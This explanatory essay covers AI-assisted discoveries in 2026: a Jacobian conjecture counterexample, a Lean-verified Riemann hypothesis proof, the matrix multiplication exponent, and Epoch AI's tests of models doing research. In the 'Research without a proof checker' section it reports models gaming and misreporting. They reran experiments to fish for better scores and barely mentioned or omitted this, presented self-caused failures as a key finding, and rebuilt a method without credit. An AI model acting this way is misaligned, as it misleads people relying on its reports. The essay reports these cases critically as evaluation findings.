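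*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement of the counterexample, a polynomial map, credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Ramos and colleagues verified the counterexample with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, and dated their work the same day as the announcement.

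The explanation came after the formula. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain that the AI gave no reasons, and they could explain which combinations of variables appear in the formula but not their coefficients. Tao's post gives a fuller, geometric explanation. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the linear expression, so three different pairs produce the same cubic. But a small change to a pair can't make the factors trade places, so multiplication is still reversible nearby. A suitable three-dimensional slice of this multiplication map is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space and gives essentially the original formula. Tao still has no fully satisfactory geometric reason why that slice works. The formula is correct whether or not Claude used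 this idea to find it.

### A proof too long to read

The Riemann hypothesis can't be settled by checking examples, unless one of them refutes it. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which encode how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood set. One consequence is that for *x* above about 2,700, the number of primes up to *x* differs from a standard estimate by less than

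√*x* × log *x* / 8π

There are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the formula limits the error to about 1.1 million. Mathematicians had checked more than ten trillion zeros without finding an exception, but there could still have been one further along.

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof made with Claude and written in Lean, a proof assistant that appeared in 2013. A fairly small program in Lean, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean reduces the need for mathematicians to check their work by hand. The proof is 17 million lines long, and a person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it.

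Most of what is known about how Alpöge and Claude divided the work comes from Alpöge. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

A proof that passes the kernel could still prove the wrong thing, for example if its author had defined the zeta function incorrectly. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore describes four checks behind the Lean and Mathlib communities' decision to certify the result a day later. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the proof without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem exactly matched Mathlib's statement. Finally, several proof checkers, written by different people in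 different programming languages, accepted an exported copy of the proof with no runnable code, so malicious code in the original files couldn't have affected their results. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged many of these checks. All 175,187 files compiled, and one independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so a version of Claude helped with both the proof and the checks. This matters little because the checkers are ordinary programs that anyone can run. People need to judge only whether a short statement in Mathlib matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.

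### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Multiplying two *n* by *n* tables of numbers in the usual way takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about *n*^2.81 operations, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many expected the true limit to be 2, since any method has to produce *n*² numbers. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model settled the question in two steps.

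In October OpenAI released an argument that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable. With that exponent, doubling *n* multiplies the work by about 4.8 for very large tables, compared with 8 for the usual method. Outside mathematicians soon confirmed the result by finding their own proofs. Rafael Pass gave a constructive proof, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam proved the bound for every number system in which one can divide. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (Shpilka, 2026) supplied an explicit algorithm.

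The second step, released on November 24, proves that no algorithm can do better. Testing could not establish this, because the claim covers every possible algorithm, including ones nobody has thought of. The proof assumes that a faster algorithm exists and uses it to repeatedly compress a network that tests whether all the items in a list are different. Eventually the network would be smaller than another theorem allows, which is a contradiction.

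OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean. The formal version covers algorithms that add, subtract and multiply, while the paper also allows division. Strassen showed in 1973 that division does not change the exponent over infinite number systems. The website Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean code for the theorem about lists from scratch, and two separate checkers accepted it (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026).

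That theorem is important in its own right. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that it gives the first lower bound of its kind, for circuits made of simple logic gates, that grows faster than the length of the list. People had wanted such a theorem since the 1970s, but OpenAI did not notice it had one until two outside mathematicians read the paper and pointed it out. The proof checker could not show the theorem's importance, only that it was true.

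OpenAI's unformalised results have been less reliable. In October it withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts from the same collection after someone found a sign error. Until then, they had presumably looked as convincing as the others.

In a more modest theoretical result, Jimenez and colleagues asked Denario, their team of AI agents, to find the hidden symmetries that keep certain modified theories of gravity free of unphysical solutions, and it did. Physicists can verify a proposed symmetry by applying it to the equations. But this was a controlled demonstration, so it is closer to the tests in simulated laboratories than to solving an open problem.

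### Results that need a laboratory

Machines were confirming hypotheses in laboratories long before language models. King describes Adam, a robot scientist that studied yeast genes in the 2000s. Adam represented its biological knowledge and competing hypotheses in formal logic, so it had an explicit world model that people could read. It chose and ran experiments to distinguish between the hypotheses, then updated the probability of each. Its successor, Eve, searched for drugs and depended more on using the results of each round of tests to choose the next. The two machines suggest that an explicit theory helps when the goal is to explain something, while a search for something that works can rely more on repeated testing.

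The protein designs from Claude and GPT-6 are among the clearest laboratory results for language models, because the developers also published the designs that failed. The two systems designed proteins for different targets, so their success rates don't show which is better.

Hypotheses about how nature works are harder to confirm. Google's Co-Scientist uses several agents to propose, debate and rank biomedical hypotheses. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a mechanism of gene transfer crucial to bacterial evolution* (2025), Penadés, Gottweis and colleagues gave it a question whose answer they had already found in the laboratory but not yet published. The question was how a family of mobile genetic elements, which need a virus's tail to enter a cell, could be present in so many species of bacteria. The system's top hypothesis was that the elements use tails from many different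 viruses, as the experiments had found.

An unpublished result makes a good test because a model can't have taken it from the literature, and researchers can check the model's answer without waiting for an experiment. But clues to the result may already be published. The team had reported in 2023 that these elements take tails from viruses, so the system had to extend a known mechanism to a wider range of viruses. That is useful scientific work, but a smaller step than proposing the mechanism itself.

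In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reported that nobody yet knew what the system does. It also reported an objection from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude while using it.

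Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times in September (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*) that Claude was not trained on users' conversations and that the company's biology team had no access to them.

A laboratory can find out whether the enzymes do anything interesting by making them and testing what they cut or change. Establishing who found them first requires records rather than experiments. If the two searches were independent, the overlap makes it more likely that the pattern in the DNA is real, though it makes Claude's finding less original. If information passed from one to the other, the overlap proves very little.

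In materials science, researchers have disputed the laboratory check itself. In 2023 the developers of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from computer calculations, and the suggested recipes came from models trained on scientific papers. Software then identified each product from its X-ray scattering pattern.

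*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that experienced chemists checked each product more strictly than the laboratory had and concluded that none was a new material. The laboratory's own check had given a success rate of 71 percent. The calculations had assumed that each element occupies its own positions in a crystal. In real crystals two elements often share positions at random, and many of the products were probably known materials of this kind. The automatic analysis of the X-ray patterns was too unreliable to reveal the difference.

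### Research without a proof checker

Most research has no check as decisive as a proof checker or a binding assay. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, has tested models on this kind of research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a better way to train language models. The test compared their methods with one that human researchers had published too recently for the models to have seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

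Claude's method produced no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gains on a generous count, but it slowed training, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15 percent. The method also seemed to be copied from earlier ones.

Both models reran nearly identical experiments and reported the better results. If results vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will beat its average by about 1.5 points. Both models had recognised in their reasoning that the reruns would inflate their scores, and Claude described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Claude's report mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them.

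The training data for newer models probably included the human method, but they still did not match its score. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method, without crediting its source. The models therefore had trouble making a known idea work, as well as coming up with one.

Epoch has also given models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. A person who understood the experiment would probably have suspected the limit first.

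*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the next round, which included the strongest models available in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. The tasks and graders all came from one organisation, Epoch, whose work is unlike chemistry or biology. But a model that can't identify its important results would have the same trouble in a laboratory, where checking them would cost more.

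### Missing failures and unrecorded help

People usually announce successful discoveries but not failed attempts. A model that solved three famous problems after trying five would be very different from one that solved three after trying five thousand, but the announcements could be identical. The protein campaigns and Epoch's tests are unusual because they include the failures. The failure rate matters to someone deciding whether to give a model a new problem, or using its successes to judge what it understands. It may not matter to a working mathematician, since failed attempts don't make a theorem any less true.

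The amount of human help is just as hard to compare. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, and Mathew prompted the question about the Jacobian conjecture, while Faisal reports that an unnamed OpenAI model wrote the paper on matrix multiplication. The number of instructions is a poor measure of help, because one suggestion from an expert can save years of searching and a thousand lines of routine instructions may contribute nothing to the central idea. Publishing complete transcripts would help, though someone would still have to judge which remarks mattered.

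Some errors may also have gone unnoticed. Jimenez and colleagues warn that machines can write plausible papers faster than people can review them, and that later models may train on the false results. Fields that use formal proofs have some protection, because a proof checker works as quickly as the machines that write the proofs. Biology has no comparable check, so a false claim about an obscure enzyme could go untested for years.

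### What it takes to find a long proof

One reading of the mathematical discoveries is that coherence doesn't matter if someone can check the output. The certificate for the Riemann hypothesis would be just as valid if Claude had contradicted itself repeatedly while producing it. The opposite reading is that no system could produce such proofs without a coherent grasp of mathematics, because one contradiction would spoil the whole argument.

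The length of a proof supports the second reading less than it seems to. Suppose each of the 175,187 files in the Riemann proof had a 99.9 percent chance of being right on the first attempt. The chance that all of them were right without any checking would be about one in 10⁷⁶. If Lean tested each file and the model rewrote those that failed, about 175 extra attempts would be enough. Much of the length may also be unnecessary. Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that a version more than 200 times shorter, at 76,000 lines, also passed computer checks.

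Lean also contains the rules of logic. The chess networks made illegal moves because they had to keep track of the board and the rules themselves. If a program had rejected illegal moves, the same networks would have played only legal ones without having learned chess any better. Lean checks every step of a model's proof in the same way, so a completed proof is weak evidence that the model could follow the rules on its own.

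Lean rejects false steps, but it accepts true steps that lead nowhere. Suppose a proof requires 100 decisions about what to prove next, each with ten true but different options, only one of which is useful. There are 10¹⁰⁰ possible paths, and Lean would accept every step on all of them. Finding the proof therefore requires good choices, and Claude apparently made them in the later stages of the Riemann proof. The Jacobian counterexample is similar evidence, since blind search would almost certainly have missed it. The models must therefore have learned a great deal about which mathematical ideas are worth pursuing.

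This knowledge could still be incoherent in Vafa and colleagues' sense. Othello-GPT updated its board using many separate local rules, and a model might likewise choose good lemmas using thousands of partial insights that sometimes conflict. GPT-5.6-Sol gave both accepted and rejected answers to the same physics questions, so a model can perform well on hard problems and still contradict itself.

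Researchers could get better evidence of whether a model understands its proof by questioning it after the discovery. They could remove one assumption from a lemma and ask fresh copies of the model, without Lean, whether the lemma still holds and which later results would fail. They could then check many of the answers in Lean. A model with a coherent grasp of the proof should give the same correct answers however the researchers phrased the questions, while one that had depended on Lean to catch its mistakes would probably contradict itself.
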